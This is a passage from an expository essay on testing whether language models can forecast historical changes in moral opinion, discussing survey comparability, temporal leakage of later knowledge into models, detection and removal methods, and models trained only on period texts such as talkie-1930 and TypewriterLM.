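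The answer may differ for other questions, so testers need a general policy. The safest is to stop scoring at 2018, though this discards the years that a modern model is least likely to have seen in training. Or they can score each forecast against both the GSS and a poll whose method stayed the same. The Pew Research Center faced the same problem when it moved its large survey of religion away from the telephone. It ran a survey by the old method alongside the new one, called a bridge study, and then sorted its questions into green ("go"), yellow ("caution") and red ("stop") according to whether their answers could be compared over time. A tester could publish a similar sorting before looking at any forecasts.

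The early years also need care because the sampling method changed. According to *GSS Sampling Design and Weighting*, the surveys from 1972 to 1974 used quotas to choose people within each block, which tends to favor those who are easy to find at home. NORC later switched to choosing everyone at random. The first figure in the series on same-sex relations, 11 percent in 1973, comes from a quota sample.

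### Before there were polls

National opinion polls began in the 1930s, so a backtest on the abolition of slavery has no poll results to check predictions against. Some researchers have tried to infer moral attitudes from books instead. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar ways get similar numbers, so we can think of them as points close together in space.

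The method uses word embeddings computed separately for each decade from 1800 to 1999, mainly from the Google Books collection of about 850 billion words. It averages the positions of the words in each of several "seed" lists, which contain words that psychologists associate with virtue and vice. To score a word such as "slavery" in a given decade, it measures the word's distance *d* from each average and makes the probability of each category proportional to e^(−d), so nearer categories get higher probabilities. It does this separately to estimate whether the word is morally relevant, whether it is positive or negative, and which of ten finer categories, such as fairness or betrayal, it fits.

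In the results, "slavery" starts the nineteenth century on the border between virtue and vice and moves steadily toward vice, with a drop around the American Civil War. "Democracy" becomes more positive. Xie and colleagues tested the method by removing one seed word at a time and using the method to classify it. It correctly classified 90 percent of the words as positive or negative and put 59 percent in the right one of the ten categories, where guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

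The comparison with actual opinion is much less convincing. It used eight topics, including abortion, gambling and homosexuality, from a 2013 Pew survey of 40 countries, and compared people's answers with the method's scores from 1990s books. The correlation was 0.48 for the share of people calling each topic acceptable and 0.43 for whether people saw a moral issue at all. With only eight topics, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The comparison also used English-language books to predict opinion in dozens of countries. And because it covered only differences between topics at one time, it didn't test whether the method tracks change, as a backtest must.

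Some of the method's output gives a tester reason to doubt it. The method lists "cheerfulness" among the ten nouns that moved fastest toward vice. It also shows "gay" gaining moral relevance over two centuries, but the word meant "spirited" in the 1800s and came to denote homosexuality only in the 1930s, so the rise may reflect the change in the word's meaning as much as any change in how people judged gay men and women. In addition, psychologists compiled the seed words in the twenty-first century, so the method measures how close a word in 1850 was to what we now list as virtues. This could make the past look as if it were heading toward the present.

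Even a perfect reading of the books would leave out most people, including those who couldn't write. American authors in 1850 were a small and mostly white minority. Enslaved people wrote very few books, so their opposition to slavery is largely missing. Prolific authors also count more than those who wrote only one book. Testers can't convert a word's distance from "vice" into a share of the population, so they can't use it to score a forecast such as "60 percent of Northerners will oppose slavery by 1860." At most, they could ask whether a forecaster predicted the direction and rough timing of a shift, and then check the answer against other evidence, such as petitions, votes and sermons.

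## Keeping later knowledge out of a modern language model

A tester has to keep the later answers from the forecaster. For a statistical model, this means deleting the data after the cutoff date. Later knowledge is harder to remove from a modern language model because training has spread what it learned about 1990 and about 2018 through the same billions of parameters.

### How later knowledge gets in

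The most obvious way for later knowledge to enter a model's predictions is through memory of published survey results, a problem that affects most of the years in Ghenis's 2010 to 2024 test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that any training text written after the date a model is supposed to assume can also reveal an outcome indirectly. For example, a gay couple's wedding announcement from 2016 is weak evidence about what Americans would say about same-sex marriage in 2018, but the training text contains many such announcements.

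A small leak can produce a large look-ahead bias. Zhang and Stadie treat leakage as a pull on an honest forecast toward the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w measures leakage, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete memory of the outcome), and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Forecasts are graded by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Suppose a model with no leakage gives a 40 percent chance to an event that then happens. Its score is 0.6² = 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast moves halfway from 40 to 100 percent, and the resulting 70 percent forecast scores 0.09. That is three quarters of the improvement from complete memory. Even w = 0.3 gives about half of that improvement.

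The wording of a question can also give away its answer, a problem that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls logical leakage. If a time traveller from 2035 asks you whether we will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade your answer, you should say yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that the answer was no. Similarly, a test could grade "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" in 2025 only if the answer was no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. One published set contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, so it could have included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in that set, and at least 10 percent in another, gave away their answers in this way.

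Their remedy is to use a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed every possible answer. This allows "What share will answer 'not wrong at all' in 2018?" but excludes "Will most Americans accept same-sex relations by 2050?" Questions that people write after the event cause a related problem, because news reports are mostly about things that happened. Paleka and colleagues got over 80 percent accuracy on one set of questions generated from news articles, using weak classifiers that exploited only such patterns. In a moral backtest, a forecaster could reason that nobody in 2026 would ask about interracial marriage in 1960 unless opinion had changed a lot. Choosing questions by a mechanical rule removes most of that clue.

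A search engine can expose a forecasting model to later knowledge even if the tester restricts the dates. Website owners edit old pages without changing the publication date, and today's ranking methods favor what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, although few people abroad had heard of it then. A similar search for what Americans wrote about homosexuality in 1965 would probably rank early campaigners above the far more common condemnations. It is safer to search a fixed archive by plain word matching.

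The tester can also leak information by trying several prompts and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, with a true average error of five points, and luck typically moves each measured error by a point in either direction. The best of the 20 will have a measured error of about three points. The tester should choose the prompt using a separate set of questions before scoring the real ones, and publish the results for every prompt tried.

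### Why moral change is a harder case

Most research on leakage concerns share prices, economic figures and elections, where the leaked information is a fact. Moral change is different because it affects the tone and assumptions of almost everything people write afterwards. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens observe in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) that a model would have to forget "not a single fact but a whole social context".

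After the initial training on text, developers train the model further on people's ratings of its answers and on written rules of conduct. This training rewards answers that fit present-day standards on race, sex and sexuality, so it strengthens the later consensus already in the model.

A model can do well on famous cases of moral change without having memorized any survey results. Suppose a tester uses an idealizing prompt, which asks what people would conclude after reflection, and tells the model to answer as a thoughtful American of 1950 who has considered interracial marriage at length. The model answers that this person would come to accept it. This matches the later consensus, but a model that ignored both the year and the instruction to reflect would have given the same answer. A test on share prices would usually reveal this error, because ignoring the date would produce a wrong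 answer.

Modern language models have difficulty imitating prose from the past. Underwood and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, and used another model to estimate when each continuation was written. The estimates clustered in the twenty-first century, even when the prompt included twenty examples of period prose. Additional training on period passages corrected the estimated dates. But when experts were asked to identify the genuine passage among four, they chose it 56 percent of the time and the specially trained model's version 30 percent of the time.

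More recent models imitate the period much better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPT-6 writes a text meant to be from 1884, the style usually dates to within four years of 1884. The model still caricatures the period, for example by making women too pious or having characters say "thee" and "thou" when nobody would have. A current model playing an American of 1950 may therefore exaggerate the prejudice of the time, which would distort a forecast in a different way.

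*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) provides the closest evidence on moral attitudes, though it tested recall rather than running a backtest. Four current models were asked how people in 40 countries had answered ten questions from the World Values Survey between about 1999 and 2023. Naming the year of the latest survey as well as the country hardly improved accuracy. In the ten countries where attitudes had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced 45 to 68 percent of the movement, depending on the model. Attitudes in six other countries had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases, counting each model and country separately.

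Models seem to learn the general direction of moral change better than its size and timing. This makes leakage of later knowledge hard to detect, because knowing the direction is enough to predict most of the famous cases correctly, and the usual detection methods test for more precise memories.

### Detecting leakage

A fake-date test checks whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later knowledge. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) applies this test to forecasts of American interest rates, inflation and economic growth a year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the latest figures and the true date, such as May 15, 2005. The other gave the same figures but dated them to early 2030. Both included an instruction to use no knowledge from after May 15, 2002. A model that obeyed would use no knowledge of current events on either date, so its two sets of forecasts should look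 alike.

The test compared 100 forecasts with the true date and 100 with the fake one, for each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. All three models tested (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed on all three quantities, most visibly around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. The models mostly identified the start of a recession when given the November 2008 figures with their true date, but emphasized inflation more when the same figures were dated 2030. DeepSeek's explanations often read as if it had reasoned only from the figures, so reading a model's explanation isn't enough to rule out leakage.

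A model can fail the test without leakage if it treats dates differently for some other reason, and it can pass despite leakage if later knowledge affects both forecasts equally. The second error is more serious for moral opinion, because a model can rely on today's consensus whatever date the prompt gives. A tester could also disguise the topic, by presenting the percentages for same-sex relations as answers about "practice A" and comparing the forecasts with those made under the real name. A difference would show that the model was using what it knows about the topic, although some of that knowledge might predate the cutoff and so be legitimate.

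Lookahead propensity measures memory more directly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They read off the probability it assigned to each answer and added two of them:

lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

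A value near 1 means that the model is almost certain of an answer from memory alone. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when news of a government loan sent the shares up by as much as 318 percent, the model assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999. The average value was about 0.88 in 2020 and fell to almost zero right after the model's training text ended in December 2023.

Remembering an outcome doesn't prove that the memory affected a forecast, so Gao and colleagues added a second step. They had the model judge from 91,357 news headlines whether each was good or bad for the company's shares, and fitted this equation to the next day's returns:

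return = b₁ × forecast + b₂ × propensity + b₃ × (forecast × propensity) + error

The estimate of b₃ was positive, meaning the forecasts worked better where the model had memorized more, which suggests leakage. A one-standard-deviation increase in propensity strengthened the link between forecast and return by about a third. The effect disappeared for headlines from 2024, which the model could not have seen.

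A tester could ask the same kind of question about a survey item, such as "Between 1990 and 2000, did the share of Americans giving this answer rise or fall?" But a model may answer "rise" based on the general trend of Americans becoming more liberal, without having memorised anything about that item. A high value would reflect that trend as well as memory. A moral backtest also has perhaps a few hundred items, not 91,357, so b₃ would be very uncertain. The measure is more useful for separating items the model seems to have memorised from those it doesn't.

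The most common check compares a model's accuracy on questions that resolved before and after its training text ended, and higher accuracy on the earlier questions is taken as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie applied this check to five leading models using only questions that had resolved after their training ended, divided into earlier and later halves. The check still indicated leakage in four of the five, although none was possible. Accuracy declines with time even without leakage, because a model knows more about the world near the end of its training than about the world a year later. They proved that forecasts and outcomes, however many, cannot distinguish this decline from leakage without some outside reference.

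They propose two such references. Honest knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden jump in error exactly at the end of training points to leakage. This works for daily questions but poorly for a survey that appears every two years. The alternative is a control model that can't have seen any of the answers:

leakage = rise in the model's error − rise in the control's error

Both rises are measured from the earlier questions to the later ones. The control can be less accurate than the model, but its accuracy without later knowledge has to decline at the same rate as the model's.

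All of these comparisons depend on knowing when training actually ended, and developers' stated dates are only approximate. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year, and it answered that it had no record of one. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. The answer may have been a guess, since reports in October had already discussed a visit, but leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff is an easy precaution.

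### Trying to remove it

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this on three kinds of knowledge. Models gave the earlier answer about 82.5 percent of the time on plain facts and 70 percent on words whose meaning had changed, but only 19.2 percent on consequences of later events. For instance, a model told to assume it is 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, but models tended to answer 2021, the year to which the pandemic delayed them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave the earlier answer to roughly 50 to 70 percent of these questions.

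Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate their cutoff date and then recall a relevant fact with its year. This raised GPT-4o's success on questions about consequences from 50 to 66 percent, under a different scoring rule. Telling it instead to "think step by step" lowered its success to 25 percent, perhaps because the extra reasoning brought up later events. Moral attitudes are more like the Olympics example than like plain facts, because the later consensus influences the model's answer even though nobody asks about it directly. Telling a model to forget is therefore weak protection in a moral backtest.

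Another approach corrects the model while it is writing. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, adjust these scores with two small helper models, one trained on material to forget and the other on material to keep:

new score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

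The number α sets the strength of the correction. When α is 1, the correction multiplies the large model's probability for a word by the keep model's probability and divides the result by the forget model's. If the large model gives a word a probability of 0.6, the keep model 0.1 and the forget model 0.4, the corrected value is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.15, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

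The correction made Google's Gemma model significantly less likely to name the real target when asked which company a firm should acquire. It also weakened the model's outdated impressions of two airlines. But it can go wrong when the helpers are set up for a different answer format from the large model. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) uses a similar method, which finds a prompt that brings out a model's memories and then damps whatever the prompt brings out. In tests on five large companies' shares, this cut one model's apparent returns in years covered by its training data by 67 percent on average. For the larger models, results in 2025, which their training data did not cover, hardly changed.

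These methods suit a list of mergers better than a change in values. For a cutoff date of 1980, the material to forget would be nearly everything published since. Even if a tester suppressed today's view of same-sex relations, the correction might also suppress a legitimate forecast that opinion would move toward that view, because both push the model's answer the same way.

The cleanest remedy, and the one Evans favors, is a model trained only on text from before its cutoff. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each learned from about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text that had been online by its cutoff. To train the models to follow instructions, they then built about 60,000 questions and answers per year, each limited to words from a source document of that year and connecting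 words such as "and" or "which". To check the cutoffs, they measured how well each model predicted the wording of news headlines from different years. The 2020 model's predictions got steadily worse for headlines after 2020, as expected if it had been trained on no later text.

A tester can also measure leakage by comparing models in the series that differ mainly in their cutoffs. Using 61,290 stock headlines, Yan and colleagues isolated the part of the 2024 model's judgments that was missing from the earlier models' judgments. Only a model that had seen later text could have produced this part, and each standard deviation increase in it was associated with an extra 0.26 percentage points of next-day return.

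The 2013 model could forecast opinion on same-sex marriage without having seen the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. But these models have only 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a tiny fraction of what leading models have, and they do no better than guessing on a standard multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge. The larger dated models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) perform almost as well as ordinary models of similar size, but they are still small. A moral backtest could use dated models as the control that Zhang and Stadie call for, even if they are too weak to be interesting forecasters.

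### A check for a moral backtest

Suppose an opinion survey runs every two years, publishes its answers within months and never changes its method. A tester evaluates a modern model whose training text ends in December 2022. The model forecasts the 2022 answers from those up to 2020, and the 2024 answers from those up to 2022. Its training text may include the 2022 answers but can't include those from 2024. As a control, dated models whose training text ends in 2020 and 2022 make the same two forecasts.

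The survey should include both obscure and famous items, which the tester can tell apart using the lookahead propensity question. It should also include items on which opinion reversed direction. The tester forecasts every item before labeling the reversals, so that the choice of items doesn't reveal the outcomes. The table shows invented average errors in percentage points.

| Items | Model, 2022 | Model, 2024 | Control, 2022 | Control, 2024 | Estimated leakage |
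|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known changes | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Obscure items | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Reversals | 7.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0 |

On well-known changes, the model's error rises by 3 points after its training ends, while the control's rises by 0.5, so memory seems to account for 2.5 points of the model's apparent accuracy in 2022. Without memory, its error that year would have been about 4 points instead of 1.5. With 30 items in each group and errors that typically vary by three points from item to item, this estimate is uncertain by about two points either way, so a much smaller test could not detect an effect of this size.

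The model shows no sign of remembering the reversals, but it does worse on them than the control in both years. If most of its errors are in the liberal direction, it is probably always predicting a move toward today's consensus. This bias, which the leakage column does not detect, would also improve the model's results on the well-known changes, so its remaining one-point lead over the control there is not evidence of forecasting skill.

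## Testing models trained only on period texts

The earliest model in the DATEDGPT series has a cutoff of 2013, when American opinion on same-sex relations had already changed a lot. A backtest on votes for women, compulsory sterilization or interracial marriage needs a model whose training text stops about a century earlier. Several groups have now built such models, and the better ones can answer a moral question in full sentences.

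### How the models are built

When it was released, talkie-1930 was the largest model trained only on period texts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that it has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works up to that date.

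In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and an earlier cutoff. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of mostly American and British text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98 percent of it from books that Harvard Library scanned. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens. Their cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946, so a tester could ask models with different cutoffs the same question.

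Almost all of these models were trained on English text, but two releases from October 2026 use other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents one trained on classical Chinese. Such models could extend moral backtests beyond Britain and America.

Texts from 1930 were published on paper, so software has to transcribe scanned pages, and conventional software makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the resulting text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text, which brings back the leakage these models are meant to avoid.

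To measure how training on old text affected performance, Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on present-day web pages. The twin did better on standard tests, especially tests of knowledge. About half of the knowledge gap disappeared when they dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and the two models were similar at understanding language and handling numbers. The twin is a useful control for a moral backtest because it differs from talkie mainly in the text it learned from.

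### Checking where their knowledge stops

One way to check a cutoff is to measure how improbable a model finds descriptions of later events. The usual measure is called surprise:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

Levine and colleagues calculated a model's surprise, in bits per byte, for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. A byte is about one letter of English, so if the model gives a 100-letter description a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁰, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

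Descriptions of recent events might be harder for any model to predict, for instance because they contain more unusual names. *Lüshi-1840* therefore recommends comparing the rise in surprise against a control model. Luo and colleagues made this comparison using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Surprise rose around the cutoff for the period-trained models but stayed roughly flat for Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data probably covered all of the events.

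The test doesn't show that talkie can predict events, because a description of a 1935 treaty may get a low surprise score just for resembling descriptions of earlier treaties. To test prediction, a tester would have to compare the scores of real events with those of invented events described in similar words. In a moral backtest, the pair could be "Most people now approve of divorce" and "Most people now condemn divorce", which differ only in the verb.

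The gradual rise may also be partly due to leakage. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the training text with a program that detects anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. Libraries misdate some documents, and old books often come with modern introductions and footnotes.

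Luo and colleagues looked for leaks by asking models to explain events and give the year. An answer meets their looser standard if it includes some correct information beyond the wording of the question, and meets the stricter one if it also gives the right year.

| Model (version trained to answer questions) | Events before cutoff, strict | Events before cutoff, loose | Events after cutoff, strict | Events after cutoff, loose |
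|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The leaks look small, but TypewriterLM's low recall of later events is weak evidence that its training text is clean. The model can recall only 6 percent of the events it was supposed to learn about, so it would also fail to recall most of what had leaked.

Two of the later events that leaked into TypewriterLM's training data were the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to journal catalogue records, which may give the year a series began instead of the year a volume was published. A volume from the 1960s can therefore be mistaken for a text from before 1913. The Civil Rights Act leak is a particular problem for a moral backtest, because knowing that Congress banned racial discrimination in 1964 gives a strong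 clue about where opinion on race was heading.

A model trained on period texts can pick up later values without learning any later facts. Suppose a library files a slave narrative under 1850, but the scanned copy includes an editor's introduction from 1960. The introduction might mention no later event and still show how later readers judged slavery, and asking the model about later presidents and wars would not reveal that influence. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may have reached TypewriterLM undetected, because finding them would mean getting specific answers from the model and judging each one.

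### Teaching the models to answer questions

After its initial training, a model can only continue a text. Developers make it conversational by training it further on examples of instructions and good replies. Modern people or models usually write these examples, so present-day values can enter at this stage even if the original training text came only from the period.

Levine and colleagues first made question-and-answer pairs from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, to judge talkie's replies to a range of new prompts, and trained talkie toward the replies Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

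Claude was grading how well the model followed instructions, not its moral views, but a judge's scores may reflect both. If a prompt asks how a husband should treat a disobedient wife, a present-day judge may score a considerate reply above a harsh one that was more typical of 1930. Levine and colleagues accept that this kind of training makes talkie's behavior less true to its period. After such training, an earlier, smaller version answered in the style of internet lists. The team hopes eventually to use period-trained models as the judges.

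TypewriterLM's developers, Luo and colleagues, put much tighter limits on the replies. Under a rule similar to DATEDGPT's, each reply may contain only words from its source passage, a text from before 1913, and a few connecting words. A program rejects any reply that breaks the rule. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for later knowledge. The developers then trained their own 1913 model to write questions, which gave them 287,860 more examples.

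Even so, some modern influence remains, because a present-day language model ranked the first set of replies and filtered the second. If that model tends to discard passages that sound cruel today, the remaining examples will make 1913 seem kinder than it was, even though every word in them is authentic. A tester can avoid most of this problem by using the base model, which has had none of this later training, and phrasing each question as a sentence for it to complete. Comparing its answers with those of the conversational version would show how much the extra training changed them.

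### Whose attitudes the answers reflect

In *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen invites readers to imagine talking to "the collective consciousness of an era". Thierry Poibeau's *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) rejects that view of the models. It argues that they represent the surviving archive, and that literacy, genre and librarians' choices determined what the archive contains.

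Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" that separates textual, discursive and population-level claims. For example, a textual claim might be that the word "divorce" often appears near "scandal" in surviving books from before 1931. A discursive claim might be that writers of the time mostly debated divorce as a threat to the family. A population-level claim would be that most Americans in 1930 opposed easier divorce. Each step up the ladder needs more evidence from outside the model. A backtest scored against surveys needs the population-level claim, because it is supposed to start from what people in general thought.

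The Chronologic benchmark, mentioned earlier, also gives evidence about the lower steps. Underwood and colleagues drew its 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. One question is about how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The correct answer is that of an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, and one of the wrong answers comes from a colonial government report. The correct answer therefore depends on who is speaking as well as the date.

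The models were scored in two ways. If a model's probabilities could be read directly, it was tested on whether it rated the genuine period text above wrong or anachronistic alternatives. The base version of talkie came first of the seven models tested this way. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, it picked the genuine text 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for its modern twin. When the models had to write their own answers, talkie did far worse than the leading modern models. On the writing tasks, its conversational version scored 33 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 72, on a scale where genuine period passages average 90.

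A tester should therefore read talkie's probabilities instead of chatting with it. Underwood and colleagues describe a possible experiment close to a moral backtest, in which a tester takes advice from a 1910 conduct book and measures how the probability a model gives it changes with the date, country or genre the model is told to assume. But they conclude that no model they tested is accurate enough yet to support that experiment. They add that because Chronologic is based on published writing, a high score on it wouldn't show that a model represents random people on the street in 1850.

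Expert judgment can't easily fill the gap. In the earlier study of anachronism, Underwood and colleagues asked specialists whether passages were plausible for a writer in 1914. Pairs of raters agreed 79 percent of the time, but they called most passages plausible, so much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Attitudes were especially hard to judge. The paper gives the example "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

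The most direct comparison with public opinion is in an appendix to Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), *Time Machine Experiments*, which is mainly about how talking to talkie affects people today. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences for talkie to complete. In 1936, for instance, Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The version for talkie was a statement about such a woman taking a job, cut off just before the verdict. They sampled 25 completions for each sentence and took the majority verdict as talkie's position.

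For eight of their twelve sentences, they could compare that position with a Gallup poll taken between 1936 and 1969. It matched the poll's majority on five of the eight, or five of seven excluding abortion, where the poll question was about a specific case.

This is very weak evidence that talkie represents public opinion. Coin flips would match at least five of eight polls 36 percent of the time, and at least five of seven 23 percent of the time. The polls came six to 39 years after most of the training text ended, so a mismatch could mean that talkie misrepresents opinion in 1930 or that opinion changed before the poll. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence about the model's "voice" and not as a test against the opinion of its own time.

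A Ranke-4B model with a 1946 cutoff would allow a fairer check, because Gallup was polling by 1935. A tester could compare the model's answers with polls from the same decade, keep only the questions on which the two roughly agree, and then ask the model to forecast opinion on those questions in the 1950s and 1960s. The model's training data may include some published poll results, but a forecaster in 1946 could have read them too.

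### What ProgressGym measured

*ProgressGym*, the project that proposed teaching algorithms how moral views change, comes closest to a ready-made backtest over centuries. It includes a small and a large model for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Its experiments use these models to represent the people of each century.

These models were not trained only on period texts, however. Each started as Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, and was then trained further on text from one century. Even the sixteenth-century model had therefore already learned from the modern internet. Another modern model had also cleaned the historical texts before this training, with instructions to translate older English into modern English. Both steps could make the centuries look more like each other, and more like the present, than they were.

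The PG-Predict task goes through the centuries in order. At each step, an algorithm adjusts a separate model based on which answers the current century's stand-in prefers. The adjusted model's answers to 5,104 questions then produce a moral profile of 19 numbers, covering topics such as honesty, loyalty and views of the world. The score, out of a maximum of 45, depends on how close this profile is to those of the stand-ins, with extra weight on later centuries.

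One group of algorithms followed the preferences of each century in turn. Another extended the pattern of earlier changes one or two centuries ahead. A following algorithm had the best score, 31.7. With the same training method, extrapolating one century ahead scored 31.3 and two centuries ahead scored 30.1. With a different training method, the best extrapolating algorithm scored 29.5 and the best following one scored 23.3. ProgressGym describes the results as exploratory, and they are not clear evidence that extrapolation helps.

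The scoring makes small differences hard to interpret. ProgressGym measures closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and equals 1 when they are proportional. Suppose one century's profile on three values is 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another's is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The order of importance is reversed, but the similarity is still 0.73 / 0.77, or about 0.95. A prediction of no change would therefore often score well.

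The models standing in for different centuries were very similar on basic moral questions. ProgressGym suggests that basic morality may have stayed fairly stable through history, but it is at least as likely that the models are alike because they all began as Llama 3. The paper also reports that the models seem to have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. PG-Predict therefore measures how well an algorithm predicts these models' answers, which may differ considerably from what people in those centuries thought.

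### A test of idealizing prompts

None of these projects reports giving a period-trained model idealizing prompts, which ask what people would conclude on reflection. Yet this experiment bears most directly on the hope behind moral backtesting. If a model trained only on texts up to 1930 gave answers to such prompts that were closer to later moral views than ordinary opinion in 1930 was, that would at least be worth explaining.

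The test should put several kinds of prompt to the same model on the same issues. Each has to be an unfinished sentence, because Yakura and colleagues found that they couldn't give talkie instructions. When they told it to avoid circular reasoning, it repeated words from the instruction and went on reasoning in circles. For married women's work, the prompts could begin like this:

- **Plain:** "Most people today think that a married woman taking a paying job is"
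- **Forecasting:** "Fifty years from now, most people will think that a married woman taking a paying job is"
- **Idealizing:** "If people knew all the facts and thought the matter over calmly, they would think that a married woman taking a paying job is"

The tester adds up the probabilities of approving and disapproving words, and repeats this with several wordings because wording matters a great deal with these models. When Yakura and colleagues asked talkie for a verdict on a woman "ending a pregnancy", it responded as if the phrase meant childbirth.

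The idealizing prompt also needs its own controls, because any sentence that starts with "if" might change the answer. The tester could use an irrelevant condition, such as "If people had eaten a good dinner", and one that makes judgment worse, such as "If people were hurried and misinformed". If all three conditions raise approval equally, the model isn't responding to the idea of reflection.

The list of issues must include causes that people later rejected. A 1930 cutoff suits this well, because national Prohibition was still in force and American states were still passing sterilization laws. The invented numbers below show the probability, in percent, that two models assign to approving words when their plain answers and forecasts are the same.

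| Reforms | Plain | Forecasting | Idealizing, model A | Idealizing, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later won | 30 | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| Later rejected | 50 | 55 | 75 | 40 |
| Opinion barely moved | 20 | 20 | 45 | 20 |

Asking about reflection raises model B's approval by 20 points for the reforms that later won, lowers it by 10 for those that people later rejected, and leaves it unchanged for the rest. It raises model A's approval by 25 points for every kind of reform, including sterilization. Model A's answers seem to equate reflection with agreeing with whoever wants change, yet model A would look slightly better than model B in a test that included only the reforms that later won.

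Model B's forecasts also differ from its predictions of what people would think after reflecting. It forecasts slightly more support for the rejected causes but predicts that people would turn against them if they were better informed. If a model gave nearly the same answers to both prompts on every issue, the tester would have no sign that it distinguishes between the two questions.

### Retrieving a minority view

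Even model B's result would have a simpler explanation. Moral views that eventually won usually had defenders long before. Books from before 1913 include the writings of abolitionists and suffragists, who often appealed to reason, justice and freedom from prejudice. A prompt about calm and well-informed people may therefore resemble the language of reform pamphlets, and the model may continue it like one. It would then be retrieving a minority's opinion rather than working out what the majority would conclude.

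An extra prompt can detect the crudest form of this problem, in which the model treats thoughtful people and reformers as the same group. The tester asks what reformers think of each cause and compares the answers with those to the idealizing prompt. If the two sets of answers rise and fall together across the list, the model is probably making this error. That would explain model A's answers but not model B's, because the reformers of 1930 would have approved of the causes that later failed.

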